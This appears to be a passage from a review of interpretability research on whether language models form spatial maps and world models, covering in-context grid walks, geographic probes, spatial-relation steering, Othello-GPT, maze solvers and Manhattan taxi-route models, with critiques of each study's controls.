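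Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a theory of that change, which Arditi cites as a possibly more complete account. They assume that attention from a word goes to four kinds of token: earlier occurrences of the same word, occurrences of its neighbors, words of any kind, and the first token of the list. These account for over 70% of the attention connections they examined in Llama-3.1-8B. From this assumption, they prove that the states of each word approach a single vector as the list gets longer, with an error bound proportional to one over the square root of the position. The bound is about a third as large at word 1,000 as at word 100, which would make the layout emerge gradually. From layer to layer, the uneven patterns then shrink relative to the smooth ones, as they do with repeated mixing on the ring.

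The theory also accounts for two details. First, the plotted grid is narrower near its edges than a true grid. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting the edges less often, while Yang and colleagues attribute it to attention, which gives more weight to words that occur more often and so in effect changes the graph. Second, the Dirichlet energy never falls to its trivial minimum of zero, although Park and colleagues had suggested that the model minimizes it. In the theory, the energy falls because the uneven patterns fade, not because the model minimizes it, and it stays above zero because the smooth patterns remain.

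Yang and colleagues don't explain why the heads attend to neighbors, and their main proof omits the residual connections. In their theory, a head averages over many earlier occurrences of the neighbors, so every single state should reflect the whole neighborhood. In Arditi's mechanism, a previous-token head copies from only one word, so each state contains one neighbor, and the full neighborhood appears only when a researcher averages the states. Arditi's separate clusters for "plane math" and "egg math" favor the previous-token mechanism, at least at layer 26. The two mechanisms could easily operate together.

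### Does the model use the layout?

Even if the grid is a byproduct, a later layer could still use it. Park and colleagues ran a small causal test of whether the model does. They changed the first two or three principal components of the state of the last word in the list to match the average for another word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbor of that other word.

| Intervention | Ring | Grid |
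|---|---|---|
| Two components | 61% | 57% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% |
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |

The effect is large, and Park and colleagues describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete. But every word has exactly one place, so moving a state to the place of "sand" also makes it more like the state of "sand". An induction head that received the altered state might retrieve the words that followed "sand" without using the layout itself. In a late layer, the state may also already contain the predicted next words, so the intervention would replace one set of predictions with another. Wurgaft and colleagues' steering along a fitted surface on a 5-by-5 word grid has the same problem.

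Ransome removed the layout instead. Ransome derived a three-dimensional subspace from ten runs with the same words in the same places. This subspace captured 93.3% of the variation among the plotted planes' axes. Ransome then deleted it while the model processed ten new walks of 1,500 words, and the probability the model assigned to valid neighbors fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left that probability at 89.7%.

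The drop shows that the model relies on something in the subspace, but the control is too weak to show that it relies on the layout. A random three-dimensional subspace holds almost none of a state's squared length. The averages of 16 words differ along at most 15 directions, and Ransome's subspace covers roughly the three with the most variance. Deleting it therefore removes at least about a fifth of the variance between the words' averages. The model may do worse because "apple" and "sand" become harder to distinguish, which would disrupt copying as well. Deleting three of the other 12 directions would be a fairer comparison.

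Ransome also tried this ablation together with removing what he or she calls copy heads. Removing 32 of these heads reduced the score to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome infers that the layout is a significant part of how these heads contribute. The 28% is close to Arditi's result for removing previous-token heads, which had already disrupted the grid. If these are the same heads, the further drop of 8 percentage points suggests that the subspace holds something besides the layout, such as the identity of the words.

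In Arditi's experiment, removing the induction heads did not destroy the geometry, which depended on the previous-token heads. The post wrongly says Arditi found that removing the induction heads destroyed both the performance and the geometry.

### Tests that try to go beyond copying

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B infers the structure as well as copying. Their prompts alternated between a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each walk, PCA showed the two layouts in perpendicular subspaces. The researchers reason that copying alone would have produced a single blend.

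However, mixing could produce the same result. If a word's place on the ring is unrelated to its place on the grid, the smooth patterns of the two graphs are nearly perpendicular. Adding half the mean of the grid neighbors and half the mean of the ring neighbors strengthens both sets of patterns, and PCA can then show them in separate components.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also patched the state of the last word from a grid run into a ring run that ended with the same word. At layer 30, the patch transferred 99% of the model's preference for grid neighbors. It also raised the scores of neighbors that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring run, which they take as evidence against simple copying. But those pairs were available in the grid run, whose list had 1,400 words for a grid with 24 connections. Induction heads in the grid run could already have copied the neighbors into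 the patched state by layer 30.

Their steering test had better controls. Adding the average difference between grid and ring states moved the model's preference by 8.7% of the full gap at natural strength and by 44.9% at five times that strength. Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The vector affects which of the two graphs the model follows, which is different from where a word lies on either graph.

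Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used a task that copying cannot solve as directly. Each place on a hidden 4-by-4 grid had four words with related meanings, such as animals or foods, and each visit produced one of them at random. The list left out certain pairs of words from neighboring places. When these pairs came up in the test, Gemma-2-27B still scored words from neighboring places higher than other words.

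Copying exact pairs doesn't explain this result, but a looser form of copying might, because the words at each place resemble one another. If the list contains "horse bread" but not "cow bread", an attention head that treats "cow" as similar to "horse" could still retrieve "bread". Giving each place four unrelated words would remove this shortcut. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the states, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the geometry contributed to the predictions.

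### Using the grid later or for another task

A model that has a map should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). They arranged the words on grids or lines of 16 or 25 places, and the expected layouts appeared in the models' average states.

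The first experiment changed only the format of the prompt. In the "prefilled" condition, the list stood at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the "instruction" condition, the list stood in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after several formatting tokens. The models usually chose a valid neighbor in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even with a list of 1,500 words. The layouts were about equally good in both conditions.

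Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. One would also expect this result if the model relied on induction circuits. An induction head matches the current token with its earlier occurrences and copies what followed them. In the prefilled condition, the current token is the last word of the walk. In the instruction condition, it is a formatting token, so the model must first retrieve the last word and then find what followed it. The instruction format may have disrupted the copying. If so, the result does not show whether the layout played any part when the copying worked.

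In the second experiment, called adaptive world modeling, the prompt follows the list with examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word lies two places below the first. The model must then apply the rule to a new word. Most versions used ten examples, but the version with the two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid used six, because only eight pairs are possible.

For one-step rules, a model can do fairly well by naming any neighbor it has seen. This strategy is right 53.3% of the time on the line of 16 words, 52.1% on the line of 25, 33.3% on the 4-by-4 grid and 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid. The open models did poorly throughout. One of their better results was about 40% accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

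Even the 40% accuracy on the two-step rule may depend little on the grid. The starting words all lie in the top two rows and the answers in the bottom two, so six examples and the question use 13 different words, leaving only three, one of which is the answer. A model that picked one of those three at random would be right a third of the time.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and above 75% for some models on the 4-by-4 grid. So the models could often work out the rule from the examples when given the positions in a usable form. In the original version, the layout was also weaker in the words' states in the examples than in their states in the walk. This is expected if the layout comes from mixing with the previous word, since the words in the examples no longer follow their grid neighbors.

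Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. They did markedly better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no errors when given explicit coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the grid's size and the kind of rule improved their results, but they still made errors. No one outside the companies can inspect these models' internal states, so it is unclear whether the models failed to find the layout or found it but couldn't apply it.

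### Examples from other grids

The difficulty depends on the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models worked examples before the problem. Each example had its own walk, arrangement of words and solved pairs for a "two steps to the right" rule. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. Lepori and colleagues had seen little benefit from three worked examples, but their examples kept every word in the same place.

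In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the worked examples hardly changed the quality of the layout. A probe that identifies neighboring words did equally well with and without them, and the Dirichlet energy stayed about the same. But the worked examples did change the subspace that held the layout. Probes trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them.

Matsutani and colleagues then removed the subspace that the probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this up to 20 times. Compared with removing random subspaces of the same size, this did more damage when the prompt contained worked examples. They conclude that the examples move the layout to a place where later computations can read it. They acknowledge that random subspaces do not control for the loss of other task-relevant information. The objection to Ransome's control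 also applies here, since the removed directions may also help distinguish the words.

Their probe has a similar weakness. They compared it with a probe on random vectors, which could do no better than chance. A harder test would have used random vectors after one round of neighbor mixing. Mixing brings neighbors closer together than other pairs, so even a probe that projects the mixed vectors onto two arbitrary directions would identify neighbors better than chance. The Dirichlet energy has the same weakness, and it was about equal in the prompts where the models failed and those where they did better.

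## Real-world maps and spatial sentences: directions found by trained probes

Context averaging requires objects that can appear in different places. A researcher can put a cup anywhere on a shelf or the word "apple" anywhere on a grid, but Paris is always in France, so averaging can't separate its location from its identity. Researchers looking for maps of the real world therefore usually find the directions by training a linear probe on the true coordinates, which risks building the geometry into the probe rather than finding it in the model.

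### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They ran each name through Llama-2, saved the state at the name's last token, and trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude. On new names, the probes' $R^2$ for the world was 0.88 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 in the 70-billion-parameter one. For the United States it rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and for New York from 0.22 to 0.36. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

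Gurnee and Tegmark checked whether the probes had merely memorized where each country lies by leaving out one country at a time during training. They measured the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. In the smallest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the middle of the map but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence, because the model could have separate features for larger regions that cross country borders.

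They also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons tracked location quite well on their own, although no one had trained them on coordinates. Setting one such neuron to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model worsened the model's predictions on Wikipedia text most at codes for tropical climates. Setting another to zero worsened them most at the word "Europe", for example in a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

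The model evidently uses these neurons for something geographical, but a neuron that detects Europe or the tropics would give the same results even if the model had no map. The paper lists only the ten contexts where each ablation did the most damage and doesn't compare these neurons with others. Its only experiment with random neurons as a control is about time. In that experiment, fixing the activity of a "time neuron" changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a movie and a book. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also decodes US locations but steers only dates, specifically the release years of songs, movies and books.

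### Pushing cities across the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the locations themselves. They used two small models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, and city names from 100 countries. After training a probe $g$ to predict coordinates, they changed a city's state $h$ in small steps that reduced the probe's error:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \eta\,\nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}\big(g(h_t),\, y\big)$$

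Here $y$ is the city's true location, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. Reversing the sign pushes the state away from the true location.

In the most direct test, GPT-Neo had to complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues altered the state of the city's last token at layer 12, then ran the remaining layers. Moving the state eighty steps toward the city's true location raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving it eighty steps away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that better coordinates helped little because the model was already close to its best, and that accuracy collapsed in the other case because spatial information had been removed.

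The two pushes are not equal in size, though. Suppose the probe is linear, its error is squared distance, and each step changes the remaining error by 10%. After 80 steps toward the target, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 0.002 degrees. After 80 steps away, it grows to about 20,000 degrees, far outside the range of real coordinates. A state that far from normal could ruin the answer whether or not the model uses the direction. The paper reports no random push of equal length for this test. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a 2025 philosophical paper, cites the experiment as an example of how to test whether a match between internal states and the world affects performance, but it relies on the large fall in performance, which is weaker evidence than the result of pushing toward the target.

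A targeted push avoids this problem. When Chen and colleagues moved the state of "Tokyo" toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. That pattern is hard to explain by damage alone. But the change was too small to alter the predicted country. The scores also came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on the last layer, not from the model's next-word predictions. Repeating the push with the sentence about countries would show whether the model answers "Argentina".

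### Maps from word statistics

Texts about Lyon and Marseille share words that texts about Osaka rarely contain. A model that learned only which words occur together would therefore give nearby cities similar activations, and a probe might recover a map from those similarities.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out when this should happen. They start from word embeddings, fixed vectors that simple algorithms such as word2vec compute from co-occurrence counts. The relevant quantity for words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

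$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words appear near each other and $P_i P_j$ is what it would be if they were unrelated. The embeddings' principal components follow the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalues give their variances. Karkada and colleagues assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the two places or times are.

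As a small example, let $M$ be 1 for a month of the year with itself, ½ for neighboring months and 0 for all other pairs. The pattern that completes $k$ waves in a year has the eigenvalue $1+\cos(2\pi k/12)$, the same factor that mixing neighbors produced on the ring of words. If we exclude the constant pattern, the two one-wave patterns account for 37% of the variance, more than any other pair, so the months form a circle in the first two principal components. For places on a map, the smoothest patterns vary slowly from one side of the map to the other. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can recover the coordinates from a moderate number of these components, under conditions that include evenly spaced places.

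Real places are not evenly spaced, so the researchers also computed the patterns numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, using only the distances between them. The leading patterns resembled those in word embeddings, a text embedding model and a large language model. The geometry doesn't require the places or dates to appear together. When they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others.

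### How much of the map word vectors contain

The theory shows that word statistics can produce a map, but it doesn't show how much of Llama-2's map they explain. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the world-places analysis with fixed word vectors in place of the model's states. When a place name had several words, Barenholtz averaged their vectors. A second version used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name. The table gives results for the 5,984 test places that have an article vector.

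| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

Without a transformer, word vectors thus explain about half the variance that researchers could hope to explain. Llama-2's starting vectors, before any layer has processed them, do about as well as GloVe. Some of the clues are surprising. Vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and vectors for places further west are closer to those for names of American universities.

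The article vectors match Pythia in $R^2$, as Barenholtz emphasizes, but Pythia's median error is half as large. $R^2$ depends heavily on a few places that the probe puts on the wrong continent, so two maps with the same $R^2$ can differ greatly in typical precision. The article vectors also have an advantage because each one is for a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer which place a name refers to.

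Predicting that every place lies at its country's average position gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. A high score on world places therefore mostly measures how well a probe identifies countries. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

Those low correlations understate what the model represents. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's states that a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe had apparently captured mostly differences between countries, since that reduced its error the most. Also removing what the word vectors could predict beyond the country lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 represents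 some of the layout within countries, and most of what it represents is not linearly predictable from the word vectors tested. The $R^2$ of 0.80 or more on US places also suggests that it represents layout within a country. But Barenholtz did not rerun that dataset, and state membership could explain much of the score, as country membership does for the world.

When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from every type of vector were less accurate than guessing the average position of the missing places. Even a model with a good map could fail this test. If coordinates vary along a curved surface, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a linear formula fitted to four continents may not extend to the fifth.

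Testing the states directly for spatial patterns also avoids teaching a probe the coordinates. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2026), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, did this with about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states. They used Moran's I, which is high when nearby places have similar values, whereas Dirichlet energy is low. They found spatial patterns in Mistral-7B's activations, but their prompts added the country, province or state to each name, and their analysis averaged over all the tokens. Places in the same province therefore shared part of their input, which by itself makes the activations of neighboring places more similar.

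The co-occurrence objection is about how a model acquires a map. It doesn't rule out that the model uses the map, since a model could learn one entirely from word statistics and still use it to answer a question about distance. Barenholtz accordingly does not claim that language models lack models of the world, and does not include interventions in the comparison. The objection is also weak against location vectors for newly described scenes, because a model cannot use the statistics of past texts to determine where a particular cup is today.

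### Sentences about two objects

Sentences such as "The watch is to the right of the radio" also describe arrangements that the model could not have memorized. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used thousands of them to look for a general representation of space inside Llama-3.2-3B. They define a spatial world model as a three-dimensional space, a set of objects, and the objects' positions in that space. If the radio is at (0, 0, 0), a watch to its right might be at (2, 0, 0). The definition covers only static arrangements. It has two testable consequences. First, opposite relations should have opposite vectors, and the vectors for "left", "above" and "in front" should be at right angles to one another. Second, the vector for a combined relation should be a sum, so "above and left" should be close to "above" plus "left".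 The next section considers whether meeting these conditions is enough for a world model.

The sentences combine about 60 household objects with six relations. Tehenan and colleagues trained probes to identify the relation from the state of the last token before the period, and the probes identified it correctly every time. Because the sentence names the relation, a probe can succeed if attention just copies a word such as "right" to the last token. The same would be true of six colors or six verbs. The probes show that the model's state records which relation the sentence mentioned, but they don't show that it represents where objects such as a watch and a radio are in a space.

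The geometry of the probe's vectors could provide better evidence. The next table shows how close the vectors in each pair were to being opposite at layer 24. The paper apparently reverses one vector of each pair before taking the cosine, so 1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular.

| Pair | All dimensions | After PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Above and below | 0.447 | 0.978 |
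| In front and behind | 0.113 | 0.995 |

Only left and right are close to opposite in the full space. The near-perfect values in the last column come largely from PCA. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ most along the direction (1, −1), where they have the values 0.71 and −0.71, so a one-dimensional plot would show them as exact opposites. Similarly, if the three pairs are perpendicular to one another and each pair has the cosine in the middle column, the first three principal components are the three differences within pairs. Projecting onto these components makes every pair perfectly opposite, including in front and behind, which are almost perpendicular in the full space.

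Sums of direction vectors follow the same pattern. The sum of "above" and "right" is 67 degrees from the vector for the combined relation in the full space, but only 7 degrees from it after projection onto two dimensions. In that plane, all four diagonal relations came within 9 degrees, which would be unlikely for random directions. But a sentence with "above and right" contains both words, so a representation that just copied the words would also be a sum. A harder test would use two sentences, one placing a lamp above a desk and the other placing a vase to the left of the lamp. The vase is then above and to the left of the desk, although neither sentence states this relation. The data section includes a prompt of this kind, but the reported tests seem to use single sentences.

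Tehenan and colleagues also report that the states of the first object cluster by the object's position. But in "The watch is to the right of the radio", the watch comes before the relation, and in Llama a token receives information only from earlier tokens. The state of "watch" would therefore be the same if the sentence continued "to the left". The clusters must come from a different token or a different kind of sentence, but the paper does not specify which.

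For the causal test, they turned the directions found by PCA back into full-length vectors and added them to the state of the final token, just before the model named where the object was. A trial counted as a success if the answer contained the intended word. Over 100 trials for each word, the success rate was 100% for above, below and left, 79% for right, 62% for in front and 5% for behind. The overall rate was 74.3%.

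The test can't distinguish a change of position, which would make these numbers impressive, from a vector that makes the model produce a certain word. The vector is added as the model is choosing its answer, and the answer is the name of the direction. The paper reports no tests with random vectors, reversed questions or a range of strengths. Song and colleagues' experiments with text location IDs are more informative because they moved the two objects in opposite directions at earlier tokens and compared the result with several controls. The failure for "behind" also counts against the proposed geometry, in which "behind" is the reverse of "in front". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it takes several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did far worse.

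### Removing spatial features

An and colleagues instead tested whether models need their spatial features to answer correctly. Besides the relational tasks mentioned earlier, they gave models sequences of turns ("You are facing north. Turn right.") and lists of operations that move a point through three-dimensional coordinates. Each question had four possible answers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few features from a very large set, and then removed the spatial features with the strongest estimated influence. Accuracy fell by 29% on the turning task and by 14.5% on the coordinate task, while removing nonspatial features had a negligible effect.

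The first figure cannot mean percentage points, because no model scored above 28% on the turning task. If it means a relative fall, accuracy dropped from at most 28% to about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model already could not track directions, and linear probes found almost no information about the final direction at any layer, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a loss of that ability. The features may instead have affected which compass point the model favored, since An and colleagues found a bias toward common answers such as north and east.

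The coordinate task gives better evidence because the Qwen models answered about half or more of its questions correctly. A companion experiment replaced middle-layer states with those from a run with one operation changed, and the outputs shifted toward the altered path. But the answers are sets of numbers, and An and colleagues attribute many of the errors to arithmetic, so the features could represent quantities in a calculation rather than places. The control could also have been stricter. The researchers chose the spatial features for their influence on the output, so a fair comparison would remove nonspatial features with equally strong influence.

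### When probes and averages disagree

Tehenan and colleagues state that a probe's direction approximates the difference between the average states of two classes. This holds only when the noise is equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated. In general, the best linear probe for separating left from right, given the same normally distributed noise in both classes, has the weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\left[\mu(\text{right}) - \mu(\text{left})\right]$$

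where the two $\mu$ are the average states and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, a paper from November 2026, uses this formula to explain why the direction that is best for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it.

Suppose the average state is (−1, 0) for objects on the left and (1, 0) for those on the right. Each entry also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.9. The mean difference is (2, 0), but the probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The second entry carries no information about position by itself, but the probe uses it to estimate and subtract the noise in the first entry. This raises accuracy from 84% with the first entry alone to 99%. However, steering along the probe's weights would also change the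 second entry, even though its average doesn't depend on the object's position.

A probe can also rely mostly on a copy of the information that the model doesn't use. Suppose position changes both entries by 2, with independent noise of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and later layers read only the first. The probe's weights are proportional to (1, 100), because the second entry is much less noisy. Pushing the activation along these weights by the natural length changes the first entry by about 0.03 and has almost no effect on the answer. Adding the mean difference, (2, 2), changes the first entry by the full 2. Ablating the probe's direction would also leave the first entry almost unchanged.

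Multiplying a trained probe's weights by the covariance can often correct its direction. In the first example, this turns (1, −0.9) into (0.19, 0), which is parallel to the mean difference. A strong ridge penalty also moves the weights toward the mean difference, so two probes with similar accuracy can give quite different steering vectors if their penalties differ.

The mean difference has the opposite weakness. It keeps everything that varies with position, including the word "right" itself, whether or not the model uses that information to locate the object. Balanced scenes reduce this problem for both methods, but nobody can balance country against location for real cities, so the average state for places in France will always contain everything else those places have in common.

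An average doesn't guarantee that steering will work, either. The 2026 study *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of finding a direction that would make a model answer correctly more often. Two of these were using a probe's weights and taking the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers. Both changed the model's outputs, but neither consistently improved performance on new questions.

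## Whether spatial geometry amounts to a world model

Tehenan and colleagues called the spatial directions they found in Llama a world model. Other researchers use the term for much less or much more. According to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), the term still lacks a precise definition, so researchers who agree on an experiment's results can still disagree about whether the network has a world model.

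### What researchers mean by the term

Suppose a model has read that a shelf holds a cup on the left, a lamp in the middle and a vase on the right. The least demanding definition of a world model requires only that we can decode this arrangement from the model's internal states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) requires a simple function, such as a linear one, from the states to a "homomorphic image" of whatever produced the data, meaning a simplified copy that keeps its structure. For the shelf, the copy could omit the objects' colors but not their order. The paper treats whether the representation has a causal role as a separate property. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, similarly defines a world model as a "compact, coherent, and interpretable" representation of the process behind the training data.

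A stricter definition also requires the representation to affect what the model does. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024) takes its definition from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who require representations to be structure-preserving and "causally efficacious". For a spatial layout to meet this definition, swapping the cup and the vase in the model's states should change its answers to match.

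Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, require coherence across the whole domain. They treat the world as a finite set of states, with rules for what can happen in each one and which state comes next. A model recovers this world if, for every possible sequence $s$,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s))$$

Here $q(s)$ is the state that the sequence $s$ leads to, $L^W$ is the set of continuations the world allows from that state, and $L^m$ is the set of continuations to which the model gives non-negligible probability. Two descriptions of the same shelf must therefore lead to the same continuations.

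The most demanding definition concerns new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model relies on the state of the world when it learns something new from a few examples. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "flexibly deployable" if it plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

A model can meet a stricter definition without meeting a weaker one. Coherence and success on new tasks are properties of behavior, so a model could have both without any spatial layout in its activations that a probe or an average would reveal.

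### Othello

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of the squares played. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%), so the model had not simply memorized games.

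Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong at least 20% of the time, while a small nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that such a probe computes the board rather than reading it from the model's activations. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, which also retains some information about the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then found that the model represents the board linearly, with discs marked as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent rather than as black or white. A linear probe for this distinction was right on 99.6% of squares.

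A probe could score well without tracking flips if most discs never change color, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probe with a baseline that assumes no disc is ever flipped. The probe achieves 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline. The model also handles passes, when a player has no legal move and the opponent plays twice in a row. The list of moves does not mark passes, but the model's top prediction after a pass is legal 98.67% of the time.

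To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's states until the nonlinear probe's output showed one disc flipped. Nanda and colleagues instead added a probe direction at every layer. Both groups compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average was 2.72 errors without an intervention, 0.12 with the nonlinear method and 0.10 with the added direction. Damage to the states might reverse a left-right answer by chance, but it is unlikely to produce the full set of legal moves for one particular board.

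However, Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes represented the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end. Changing the represented board in these late positions still changed the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task.

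### Mazes

Spies and colleagues trained transformers to solve small mazes. The input lists the open connections between neighboring cells in random order, separated by semicolons, followed by the start and the target. The model then has to write out the path. The two models they examined, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of the mazes.

In the first layer, attention heads copy the names of two connected cells to the semicolon that follows them. Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections at those semicolons. Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan combines a connection's own feature with one that all connections share. Switching on a feature could make the model use a connection that was missing from the input, and switching one off could make it avoid a connection that the input included.

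Features were easier to switch on than off. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. However, they made a larger change when adding a connection than when removing one. To add a connection, they set its feature at every semicolon in the list to the highest value they had observed. To remove one, they set the feature to zero, which mattered at only one semicolon because it was almost always zero elsewhere. The names of the two cells also remained in the input, where later layers could still access them. These two factors may explain the asymmetry. The evidence for it also comes only from Terry, because all removals failed in Stan, which could not handle inputs with the extra connection that the experiment was supposed to remove.

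These features are a map in the same sense as a list of connections. The experiment does not require neighboring cells to have similar vectors, so a model can use the structure of a space without map-like geometry.

### A street map with gaps

The strongest evidence against coherent maps comes from a study of taxi rides in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues converted journeys between 4,580 intersections into lists of compass directions, each beginning with the origin and destination. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

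Their compression test takes two routes to the same intersection, both headed for the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after each. Their distinction test takes two different situations, finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them, and measures how many of these the model accepts only in that situation. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The table gives percentages.

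| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

So a probe can locate the taxi in a model that cannot find its way after a detour. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 68% of them would include no detour. The model completed 66%, which suggests that it recovered from almost no detours.

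The low distinction scores are harder to interpret. The definition requires a model to accept every legal continuation, but a model trained on shortest routes has correctly learned that drivers seldom double back. Its score therefore doesn't separate streets it hasn't learned from streets it has learned that drivers are unlikely to take.

Compression is also a strict test. A model fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations includes a turn with a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. If those continuations averaged 50 turns and disagreements were independent, one disagreement in about 2,000 turns would make the model fail half the time. The random-walk model's score of 50% could therefore come from a map that is nearly right everywhere. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from that model's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible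 directions. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, was much closer to the real one.

They also applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained. The probe results in this table are from Li and colleagues. The detours replaced moves with random legal ones.

| Training games | Squares decoded by the best probe | Compression | Distinction | Legal games, 10% detours |
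|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 90.6 | 0 | 27 | 5 |
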